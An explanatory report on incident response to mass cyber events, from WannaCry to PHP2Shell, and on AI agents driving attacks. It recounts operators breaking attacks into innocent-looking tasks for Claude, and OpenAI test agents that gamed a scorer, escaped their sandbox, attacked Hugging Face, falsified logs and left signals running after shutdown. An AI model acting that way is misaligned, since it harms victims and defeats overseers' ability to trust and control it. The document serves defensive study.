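# Responding to many AI-driven cyber incidents at once: lessons from WannaCry, NotPetya, Log4j and MOVEit

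## Four mass-exploitation events and how incident response works

Incident response is the work of confirming, investigating, containing and recovering from a security incident. An incident is one organisation's case of unauthorised access, damage or data theft, or a serious suspicion of it. Few organisations employ everyone they would need for this work, so most also rely on outsiders such as a hired response firm, an insurer, a national cyber agency or the maker of the affected software. This is a sensible way to save money unless many other organisations need the same outsiders at the same time.

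In a mass exploitation, attackers use one flaw, or one piece of malware (malicious software), against very many organisations within days or weeks. WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017, were malware that spread by itself. Attackers also exploited flaws in two software products, Log4j in 2021 and MOVEit in 2023. Another emergency, PHP2Shell, followed in October 2026 over flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers can use AI too, including AI agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out many steps with tools and little human direction. The four older events are the best record of how a mass response goes wrong, but people drove the attacks in all of them, so it is unclear how many of their lessons apply to AI-driven attacks.

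### One incident, from alarm to restored service

In an invented but ordinary case, a housing association has 400 staff and an IT department of five. It sends tenants' records to its auditors through a file-transfer server, a machine for exchanging large or sensitive files. On a Tuesday morning, the monitoring software raises an alarm because the server sent out far more data than usual overnight.

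The in-house team responds first. It has to confirm that there is an incident, since many alarms have ordinary explanations, such as a rescheduled backup. Someone at the association reads the server's logs, finds an administrator account that nobody remembers creating, and calls the head of IT to report an incident.

The next step is containment, in which the team takes the server off the network and disables the strange account. Disconnecting the server stops further loss, but it also stops the service, and switching it off altogether can wipe evidence that exists only in its memory. A careful team copies what it can first, but a frightened team often skips this step.

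By midday somebody has called the insurer. Cyber policies commonly come with an emergency phone line and a list of approved response firms and lawyers, and a client who hires a firm outside the list may have to argue over who pays. The insurer leaves the investigation to the response firm, but in practice it has a large say in which firm is hired and how many hours that firm can bill.

The hired firm supplies the specialists whom a housing association cannot justify employing. They use logs and disk copies to establish how and when the intruder got in, which other machines they reached and what data they took. They usually look for a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and signs of an exploit (a working way to use that flaw). An exploit can emerge years after the first signs of a vulnerability. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation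 described how a developer saw the first signs of one of the PHP2Shell flaws in 2024, when nobody could find a concrete way to attack through it. A researcher reported a way to do so in August 2026.

A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists, so a victim can install every available update and still lose its data. This happened with MOVEit, a file-transfer product. According to *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, a running tally of victims by the security company Emsisoft, attackers had been stealing data since at least 27 May 2023, and the patch came out on 31 May.

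Investigators can usually draw on indicators of compromise from other victims' cases. These are traces, such as a file fingerprint or a network address, which show that a known attack has reached a system. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US federal police and cyber agency, gave MOVEit customers a list of such fingerprints on 7 June 2023, eleven days after the attacks began. It also included ready-made search rules for the program that the attackers had planted, and a way to check for administrator accounts that should not exist. A match is strong evidence of a break-in, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence of safety, since the list covers only what somebody has already found elsewhere.

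The same advisory shows why investigation has to come before repair. The FBI and CISA warned that if a victim rebuilt the web server but left the database alone, the intruders' accounts would remain in the database and could let them back in.

A national agency will probably not send anyone to a housing association. It helps a victim of that size mainly by seeing many cases at once. FBI and CISA asked victims to report the date, time and place of the incident, the kind of activity, the equipment, the number of people affected and a person to contact. An agency can learn little from one such report, but by comparing several hundred it can see that the same thing is happening everywhere and warn organisations that have not noticed yet. CISA also keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, and it added the MOVEit flaw on 2 June.

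Normally only the software maker can write the patch, because only the maker controls the code. Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, sent its customers a warning on 30 May and the patch a day later, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Progress issued patches for two more critical flaws on 9 and 15 June, so a diligent customer patched the same product three times in about two weeks. For open-source software, which anyone may use and change, the maker may be a handful of volunteers or a small foundation, and customers may have no support contract or phone number to call.

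Recovery comes last. The association's own staff do most of it because they know that rent payments have to work by Friday and the photo archive can wait. They rebuild the server from a clean copy, install the patch, change passwords and keys, and restore data from backups. They then test the server, reconnect it, and watch it closely for some weeks. Meanwhile, lawyers work out whom the association must notify about the stolen records. The stages of the response don't run in a neat order. If an investigator finds a second infected machine on day six, everyone goes back to containment.

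### The five events

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. It struck on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2018), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and related services, though it locked only 34 of them out of their devices.

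NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread through the internal networks of firms that did business in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of other software packages by the time its flaw became public in December 2021. The *CSRB Review* was the first inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts. It called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that unpatched copies of Log4j would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

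A criminal group called Cl0p carried out the MOVEit thefts. It copied data and threatened to publish it, without locking any files or systems. Most of its victims had never used MOVEit themselves, because the stolen files were held by their suppliers.

People still disagree about what PHP2Shell was. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, released patches for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. On 11 August, a researcher at the security firm Calif had reported a working attack, and OpenAI had independently reported the same underlying problem. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline when the news came out, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

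*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attempts to use the flaws had begun on 17 October, four days before the patches. Attempts reached the millions within a day of the announcement. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, admitted expecting attackers to be much faster. Evidence of real use came later. In the second week, the security writer Sanabria noted that attackers had used the flaws against honeypots, which are decoy systems set up by researchers, but knew of no breach at a real organisation. SC Media UK summarised the situation in its headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

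Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credited the small number of victims both to the quiet distribution of patches to large web hosts before the announcement and to luck, since the flaws were hard to use. Nobody has established how much each contributed, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. PHP2Shell tested warning, searching and patching on an enormous scale, but so few victims needed investigation or recovery that it hardly tested either, which limits what we can learn by comparing it with the older events.

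| Event | Date | Way in | What the attacker wanted | Number affected | How the acute phase ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | A Windows flaw for which a patch already existed; the malware spread by itself | Ransom | More than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries | That evening a researcher activated a "kill switch", a web address that the malware looked up before locking a machine |
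| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | A poisoned update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside company networks | Destruction, disguised as a demand for ransom | No agreed count; victims in dozens of countries | New infections tailed off within days; victims rebuilt their networks over weeks |
| Log4j | December 2021 | A flaw in a component inside thousands of software packages | No single attacker and no single aim | No reliable count | No clear end; the Cyber Safety Review Board judged that the event was "not over" |
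| MOVEit | From 27 May 2023 | A zero-day in a file-transfer product | Data to use for extortion | Emsisoft counted 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people by June 2024 | The patch of 31 May closed the way in; victims kept coming forward for months |
| PHP2Shell | 21 October 2026 | Two critical flaws in the PHP language, found with AI help | Unknown | No count of break-ins; 5.1 million internet addresses ran PHP, not all of them vulnerable | The feared wave of break-ins did not come; many servers stayed unpatched |

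The last column makes the defenders' response look better than it was. On 19 November PHP's developers patched another seven critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of those patches repaired an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### Concurrency and shared cause

Two things set these events apart from a bad year of ordinary incidents, and they pull in opposite directions.

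The first is concurrency, which means that many incidents are open at the same time and compete for the same responders, information and supplies. By Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, the long-run average number of open incidents equals the number that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one stays open. If a country has a thousand incidents a year and each takes four weeks to close, about 19 arrive in a typical week and about 77 are open at any moment. If the same thousand arrived over one weekend, all of them would be open on Monday, about thirteen times the usual load. The load would also last longer, because a case that has to wait for an investigator stays open for more than four weeks.

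The second is shared cause, the single flaw or malware behind many incidents, which helps responders. Suppose, hypothetically, that a thousand unrelated incidents break out in the same week, with causes such as stolen passwords, dishonest employees and old servers. If finding the cause takes 40 hours per case, and the local work of checking, cleaning and restoring takes another 60, the total is 1,000 × (40 + 60), or 100,000 hours. If one flaw were behind all thousand incidents instead, investigators would need to understand it properly only once. Even if that took them 2,000 hours, the total would be 2,000 + (1,000 × 60), or 62,000 hours. Everybody can use the findings about a shared cause, but local work still grows with every victim.

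WannaCry was the most extreme example, because one researcher's discovery protected machines worldwide, including infected ones that the malware had not yet locked. The MOVEit patch also protected many organisations, though on a smaller scale. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told Insurance Journal that many had installed it before the attackers reached them. Tetra Defense, a hired response firm, handled dozens of MOVEit cases, and its investigators would have had far less to work out in the last than in the first.

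Whether a thousand incidents are unrelated or share a cause, the victims compete above all for experienced investigators. They also compete for lawyers, the insurer's approval, the national agency's attention, replacement equipment, and someone trustworthy who can tell them what is going on. When the incidents are unrelated, the demand on software makers is spread over hundreds of companies, but when they share a cause, every victim wants the same patch from the same company's engineers in the same hour. Every victim will also repeat any mistake in the first instructions.

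Shared causes can also spread through suppliers, which makes incidents hard to count. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive found that the MOVEit attackers had directly compromised at least 100 customers, while more than 2,700 organisations had become victims by January 2024. The number of direct compromises is probably much higher than 100, because the same analysis traced 84% of known victims to a supplier, which leaves more than 400 others. One breached server, at the National Student Clearinghouse, exposed data from 1,009 American colleges and universities. These roughly one thousand incidents required only one technical investigation, which the colleges could not do themselves because they did not own the server. Colorado State University did not use MOVEit, but six different suppliers each exposed its data.

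Organisations that attackers never get into can also add to the load on responders, because ruling out a break-in takes skilled people. In May 2017, 46 English trusts reported disruption without reporting an infection, and the National Audit Office found that some had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. The hundreds of websites that went offline in October 2026 are another example.

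### Worse in degree, different in kind

If AI agents drive the next mass event, almost every part of the response could get worse, either in degree or in kind, and the two call for different preparations. A failure is worse in degree if more of the old remedy, such as people, hours or spare machines, would fix it, and different in kind if no amount would.

Someone with a leaking roof puts a bucket under the drip. In heavier rain they need three buckets and have to empty them more often, but buying buckets is still the right idea. If the river comes up through the floor, no number of buckets will help, because there is nowhere left to empty them.

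The size of an event does not determine whether a remedy fails in degree or in kind. Faster patching, for example, would have prevented most of the harm WannaCry did to the NHS, so that failure was one of degree. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent out alerts about patching in March and April. Faster patching could not have helped the first MOVEit victims, because no patch existed on 27 May 2023. A customer with ten times the staff would still have lost its data. Patching quickly could still help customers whom the attackers had not reached by 31 May, when a patch was available. The same remedy can therefore fail in kind for some victims of an event and only in degree for others.

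Some failures have more than one cause. The PHP developers suspected one of their two flaws in 2024 but did not fix it for two years. The PHP Foundation blamed the delay on a shortage of people with the right knowledge and on a security team that decided by consensus and could not agree on which imperfect fix to ship. More developers would have eased the shortage, but they would not have ended the disagreement and could easily have prolonged it. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

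It is hardest to judge whether more staff would help when the constraint is time, because extra people shorten many tasks only up to a point. When details of PHP2Shell began to leak, the foundation moved its announcement forward by a day, but Greig reported that it said it could not publish immediately because the fix was not fully packaged. A bigger team might have saved some hours, but no team could have eliminated the delay, because someone still has to build, test and distribute a patch. Hiring helps only while attackers need longer to produce a working exploit than the minimum time those steps take.

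## How AI agents cause many incidents at once

AI agents have already caused incidents in two ways. Directed agents attack because a person told them to, and undirected agents cause incidents that nobody ordered, usually while trying to finish another task. The difference matters to responders because the person behind a directed attack wants money or secrets and may come back, whereas the company behind an undirected attack would probably want to stop it if it knew.

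### Agents that people directed

The first large case on record was a spying operation that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

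The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved three later steps: moving from scouting a network to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go deeper into it, and deciding which data to take.

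These approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator reviewed the work in two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the longer runs needed the longer reviews, one operator could in theory have kept 18 to 30 attacks going at once. Anthropic's overall estimate that people did 10 to 20% of the work suggests a lower figure, perhaps five to ten.

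The operators also had to check Claude's output, because it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic needed ten days to map the full extent of the campaign, even though it ran the model and could see the model's activity. It banned accounts as it found them during those ten days.

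The next campaign required much less skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. According to an account of Amazon's findings on longform.social, the attacker got into weakly protected devices without exploiting any software flaws. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found AI-written attack plans and the code for custom tools on the attacker's server, and that they compared the operation to an assembly line.

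On several victims' networks, the attacker got past the firewall and into the systems that control accounts, stole password databases and targeted backups, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*. Amazon thought this might be preparation for ransomware. Whenever the attacker met stronger defences, they moved on to another target.

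By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own framework. ARTEX, a free program from China, uses AI agents for penetration testing, the simulated break-ins that companies normally hire specialists to carry out. In late September and early October, an attacker used it against South Korean banks. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated and judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). The attacker wrote instructions on how to conduct the tests, left ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services, and asked Claude where to sell the stolen data. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the attacker also used models from other companies, which would make it harder to stop the agents by having a model provider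 cut off access.

*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven financial institutions lost data on at least 68,000 people, and that the police assigned 28 investigators. About 25,000 customers were affected at Shinhan Bank, but only 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Investigators cannot know in advance which losses will be small, so Hana may need almost as much of their time as Shinhan.

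A separate South Korean case offers a rough before-and-after comparison. In October 2026, Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations since September 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The alleged ringleader began using ARTEX and an AI coding agent at the end of August 2026. In the following 44 days, this one hacker broke into 60 companies, according to 何's Taiwanese news report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (2026). That leaves about 30 victims for the previous twelve months, so the rate rose about sixteenfold, from roughly one victim every twelve days to more than one a day. Some of the increase may have come from practice, and recent victims may be easier for the police to find. Only 15 organisations had reported any damage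 by the time of the announcement, so most victims had either not noticed or kept quiet.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but in late November the FBI warned that copies and a paid edition were still in use, and that one copy contained a backdoor for someone else, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). By then, researchers had found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Some of the others may belong to legitimate testers. In Japan, the security firm GMO linked about 20 targets to a single ARTEX system and found six more sets of servers from which attackers were using AI, according to EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese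 Companies* (2026). Eight Japanese companies disclosed leaks in September or October.

Other free tools do similar work. The security firm TrendAI examined a server from which somebody had run one of them, CyberStrikeAI, in October 2026 (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). The tool divided the work among 44 agents, from the first search to the final report. The agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. They may have got into far fewer.

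Another security firm, SOCRadar, gave the name CyberXero to a Russian-speaking criminal operation that breaks into systems and sells the access. According to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026), the operation used Claude Code to run 51 specialised agents. A single automated run scanned 4,708 targets, got into the administration pages of 429 websites and planted 32 remote-control programs within 61 seconds. But for Ukrainian energy companies and other critical infrastructure, CyberXero picked its targets carefully and worked by hand.

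| Campaign | Dates | Targets | Known successes | Work done by AI | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detected mid-September 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful | 80–90% of tactical work | Choosing targets; approving break-ins, use of stolen passwords and data to take |
| FortiGate | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | Weakly protected firewalls | More than 600 devices | No percentage; plans and tools | Running the campaign with AI help |
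| ARTEX, South Korean banks | Late September to early October 2026 | Financial firms | At least seven institutions | No percentage; finding weaknesses and breaking in | Writing the instructions; looking for buyers |
| ARTEX, Seoul police case | 31 August to 13 October 2026 | Hospitals, schools, businesses | 60 organisations | No percentage | Extortion |
| CyberStrikeAI | October 2026 | At least 19 organisations | Unclear | Every stage, including the reports | Unclear |
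| CyberXero | Since at least July 2026 | 4,708 in one run | 429 website administration pages; data theft from four Ukrainian organisations | Scanning, breaking in and follow-up | Attacks on critical infrastructure |

Most of this evidence exists because the attackers were careless. Amazon, CrowdStrike, TrendAI and SOCRadar all found servers that attackers had left open to the internet, and Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's model. An attacker who secured their servers and ran a model on private machines would leave neither kind of trace. There are probably more campaigns than anyone has counted, and the undetected attackers are probably more skilled.

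### Agents that nobody ordered

The largest undirected incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. The fullest independent account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

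OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they reached one another, and then the internet, through weaknesses in the computer systems around the test. From the evening of 8 July they exchanged advice on a message board they had built. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

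The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, though OpenAI had never put such a check in place. A responder at Hugging Face who considered the usual motives (ransom, spying or sabotage) could hardly have guessed the agents' aim.

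The attack took about three days. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys left exposed online. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. Another agent did the same and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on the servers.

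Around the start of 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access to its infrastructure on 13 July, and the agents' records support this. Hugging Face therefore ended the attack, but only after most of the agents had stopped for some other reason. The seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on for the investigation did not include who first noticed the attack. OpenAI also reported that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after 13 July, so cutting off their access to Hugging Face did not end the wider problem.

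The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI computing to analyse this one incident, which involved some 1,300 very long records of individual agents. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. At least 96 of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The false entries that METR found were small experiments, and the agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the scorer and weren't thinking about human readers. But responders rely on logs to establish what an intruder did, and within five days these agents had worked out how to falsify them.

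Another OpenAI agent, which got into a restricted portal for Medicare statistics in Australia on 18 June, went unnoticed for much longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) sets out the dates. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency concerned, told the country's cyber authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later.

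The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026). Smalley described the target as a database with personal data on most Australians, but *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any individual's records. OpenAI has since apologised and changed its rules so that it notifies victims quickly. It pointed to a more recent case in which it did so within 48 hours.

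A criminal who wants to be paid has to contact the victim eventually. An undirected agent has no reason to, so the victim may find out only if the company that ran the agent notices the intrusion, investigates it and calls. In the Australian case, the company took almost a month after the discovery to inform just one government. If its agents had got into several hundred organisations, it would have had to contact all of them.

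### Speed, copies, variation and adaptation

Four properties of AI agents matter to responders: they act fast, many copies can run in parallel at low cost, their attacks differ from one another, and they adapt to the defence. The evidence is considerably better for the first two.

Agents have sped up the part of an attack that used to depend on a person's judgement, which is working out how to get into a particular network and what to do there. WannaCry spread quickly without AI, but it did the same thing on every machine. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude carried out several operations per second at its peak. In the first four days of July 2026, agents in another campaign took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion*. The attackers then moved on to suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

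Some of these attacks are still slowed by waiting for a person to approve each next step, but attackers can remove that approval. One agent chose its targets and attacked them after a single human instruction, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026). It failed because the systems it tried were properly configured. TrendAI (2026) reported an agent that explored a target's network and moved through it without help. A mass event in which agents do this at thousands of organisations is still only a projection.

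Parallel copies are also well documented, from the 44 agents of CyberStrikeAI to the 1,200 on OpenAI's message board. Little's law, which multiplies the rate of new incidents by the time each stays open, gives a rough estimate of the load on responders. Suppose that each victim in the Seoul police case had noticed the attack immediately and needed four weeks of work. The alleged ringleader would have kept about two incidents open at any time before adopting AI, and about 38 afterwards. Ten such hackers would have kept about 380 open.

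It is harder to show that the copies are cheap, because attackers do not publish their costs. ARTEX is free, however, and the Seoul group's other costs were probably low. The group asked 38 organisations for a total of about $272,000, or roughly $7,000 each, and demands that small make sense only if an attack costs very little. Extortion gangs have lacked the time to deal with many victims at once, and cheap copies could ease that shortage.

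The evidence on variation is mixed. According to daily.dev's *Vibe hacking*, two campaigns against governments and financial firms in Latin America used agents that wrote new attack scripts as they went, making security software less likely to recognise a known tool. The groups behind them were separate but worked in similar ways, which Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング* took as a sign that the technique was already widespread. Scripts that differ from victim to victim make indicators of compromise less useful, because a file fingerprint from one break-in will not match the next.

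But both groups also relied on well-known hacking tools, as GTG-1002 had done, and those tools leave familiar traces. CrowdStrike linked the attacks on the South Korean banks through a single network address. In these cases, evidence from one victim could still help another. Nobody has documented a campaign in which every attack was so different that responders had to start from nothing each time.

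Another kind of variation, in how the attacker gets into each victim's systems, is already common and may matter more. The attacker got into one South Korean bank through a service where brokers check on loans, and into another through a system for staff who work on their phones. The attacker used the same tool against the banks but exploited different flaws, so no single patch could have protected them all, and investigators had to work out each way in separately. A shared cause saves responders work, but much of that saving would be lost in an event of the ARTEX type, and all the victims would still need help in the same week.

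Adaptation is the least certain of the four. Many real incidents show a weak form of it, in which the attacker meets resistance and moves to another target. The FortiGate attacker did this, as did the agent in the University of Texas account, which concluded that its first target was too rare to be worth the effort and began comparing other products by how many organisations used them. A business that improves its defences benefits when attackers move on, but the total number of incidents will not fall much while enough easier targets remain.

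In the stronger form, an agent would notice what responders are doing and work around it. The closest case happened inside OpenAI's test systems, where agents kept changing their methods as each one failed and built a monitor to warn one another when the systems restarted. They also left automatic signals that sent back information after an agent's run had ended, so stopping an agent did not necessarily stop everything it had set up. But none of these cases includes a long contest with live responders over a victim's network, and at Hugging Face, cutting off access worked. The idea that agents will shift to new accounts and servers as fast as responders close the old ones is a projection, though not a far-fetched one, given what these agents did when the obstacle was a scorer.

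### How much of this is new

Several firms that investigated these campaigns think the novelty is easy to overstate. TrendAI wrote that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". A lot of evidence supports this view. The FortiGate attacker needed no software flaw, and in one of the Japanese cases the victim's server still had its default password. The security company Palo Alto Networks reviewed 750 incidents and blamed weak login protection, poor monitoring and badly configured systems more than AI, according to the account on longform.social. Eventus Security said that strong security settings could stop even the agents in the Latin American campaigns from getting further.

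Some of the attackers also had more experience than some accounts suggest. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea said that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease, but the alleged ringleader in Seoul, who had no formal training in computing, had spent about three years carrying out simulated attacks for a security company. Experienced people ran two of the three operations against Japanese targets that TrendAI examined. No directed AI campaign has come close in size to older events such as Cl0p's MOVEit campaign, which reached more than 2,700 organisations without any AI agents.

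These are good arguments about prevention, because they mean that familiar precautions still stop many AI-driven attacks. They are less reassuring about response, because sixty companies breached through the same kind of weakness need sixty investigations, even if that weakness has been known for twenty years. TrendAI made a similar point when it added that attackers can now try thousands of entry points at once.

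Some of the sceptics' evidence is also becoming outdated. Claude's false reports held GTG-1002 back in 2025 because a person had to check everything. By July 2026, the agents on OpenAI's message board were doing some of that checking, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face only after a second agent had confirmed that the method worked. An attacker who can run many copies of an agent cheaply can use some of them to check the others' work.

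Good passwords and careful settings will not necessarily protect a system against an unknown flaw. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI, while they were preparing a large-scale attack, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report*. AI also helped find the PHP2Shell flaws, though the people who reported those wanted them fixed. If criminals find an unknown flaw in a widely used product and give it to a few hundred agents, responders could face a shared cause on the scale of MOVEit, with a different intrusion to investigate at every victim.

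## Recognising a mass event and putting someone in charge

Responders learn of a mass event through separate complaints. Each victim sees only its own locked computers or missing files, so usually only a body that hears from many organisations can notice that the cases are connected. Someone then has to declare an emergency, which frees staff from their normal duties and starts a prepared plan, and someone has to take charge. These steps took the English health service a whole Friday afternoon in May 2017.

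### WannaCry in the health service, hour by hour

According to the National Audit Office, the first trusts reported problems late on the morning of 12 May. At 1:06 pm the news reached the emergency team at NHS England, the national body that coordinates the health service's response to disasters such as train crashes and bombings. By about then, four trusts had reported ransomware, according to Smart's *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018), an inquiry by the health service's chief information officer.

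Four reports were already strong evidence of a common cause. Suppose English trusts normally suffer 50 serious ransomware attacks a year between them, at random times. A year has 4,380 two-hour periods, so each would average 50 ÷ 4,380, or about 0.011 attacks. The chance of four or more in any given period is then roughly 0.011⁴ ÷ 24, which is less than one in a billion. Timing alone was enough to link the cases by lunchtime, but not to show how the malware was getting in or what a hospital should do about it.

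By 4 pm the number of trusts had risen to 16, and NHS England declared a major incident. Sir Chris Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, later admitted to MPs that officials "could have been slicker" in the three hours before the declaration (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). He said that one of the hardest decisions in any crisis is judging when trouble at a couple of hospitals has become a national emergency. The National Audit Office added that a cyber attack is harder to assess than a transport accident because it is less visible and has no single location.

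The declaration did not settle who was in charge. The Department of Health normally led on cyber security, but NHS England ran the response to operational emergencies, and WannaCry was both. The National Audit Office says it was decided at 6:45 pm that NHS England would lead, whereas Smart says NHS England was coordinating the response from 4 pm. Both may be right, since NHS England could have started holding conference calls before everyone had agreed that it was in charge. But between those times, hospital managers would have had trouble finding out whose instructions to follow.

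The department had a plan that set out who should do what, but had not tested it with local organisations. The chief information officer told the Public Accounts Committee that this was "purely timing", because WannaCry struck before the planned tests. This is a weak excuse, since two official reviews had warned the department about cyber attacks ten months before WannaCry.

Hospital staff had no practised plan, so some rang NHS England or NHS Digital and others rang the local police. Smart found that hospitals tended to ask NHS Improvement, the body that supervised them, while NHS England and NHS Digital were each asking the hospitals for information. Hospitals therefore answered the same questions several times while trying to save their computers.

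NHS Digital sent its first bulletin to the whole health service just before 5 pm. NHS Digital's head of security, Dan Taylor, called this "three hours too late" in Computer Weekly's *CW500* and said the organisation had preferred to wait for checked information rather than send something 80% right. Taylor now recommends sending a short message at once, even if it only promises another in 15 or 30 minutes, because people who hear nothing make poor decisions.

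Many trusts had disconnected themselves by then. According to Digital Health's *NHS Digital’s WannaCry response was “let down” by poor comms* (2017), NHS Digital never told them whether the national email service was safe, so some cut it off, and others left the network that connects health service sites. Leaving the network was reasonable because WannaCry did spread across it, but the National Audit Office reported no case of it spreading through the national email service. Smart notes that officials at first assumed WannaCry arrived in deceptive emails, which may be why switching off email seemed sensible.

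The delay in advice led trusts to disconnect, and they then could not receive the advice when it came. NHS Digital issued about 12 notices over the weekend, but one of its managers told Digital Health that some organisations missed them because they had "pulled the drawbridge up". At Sheffield's teaching hospitals, which WannaCry did not infect, the IT team got its information from the BBC website.

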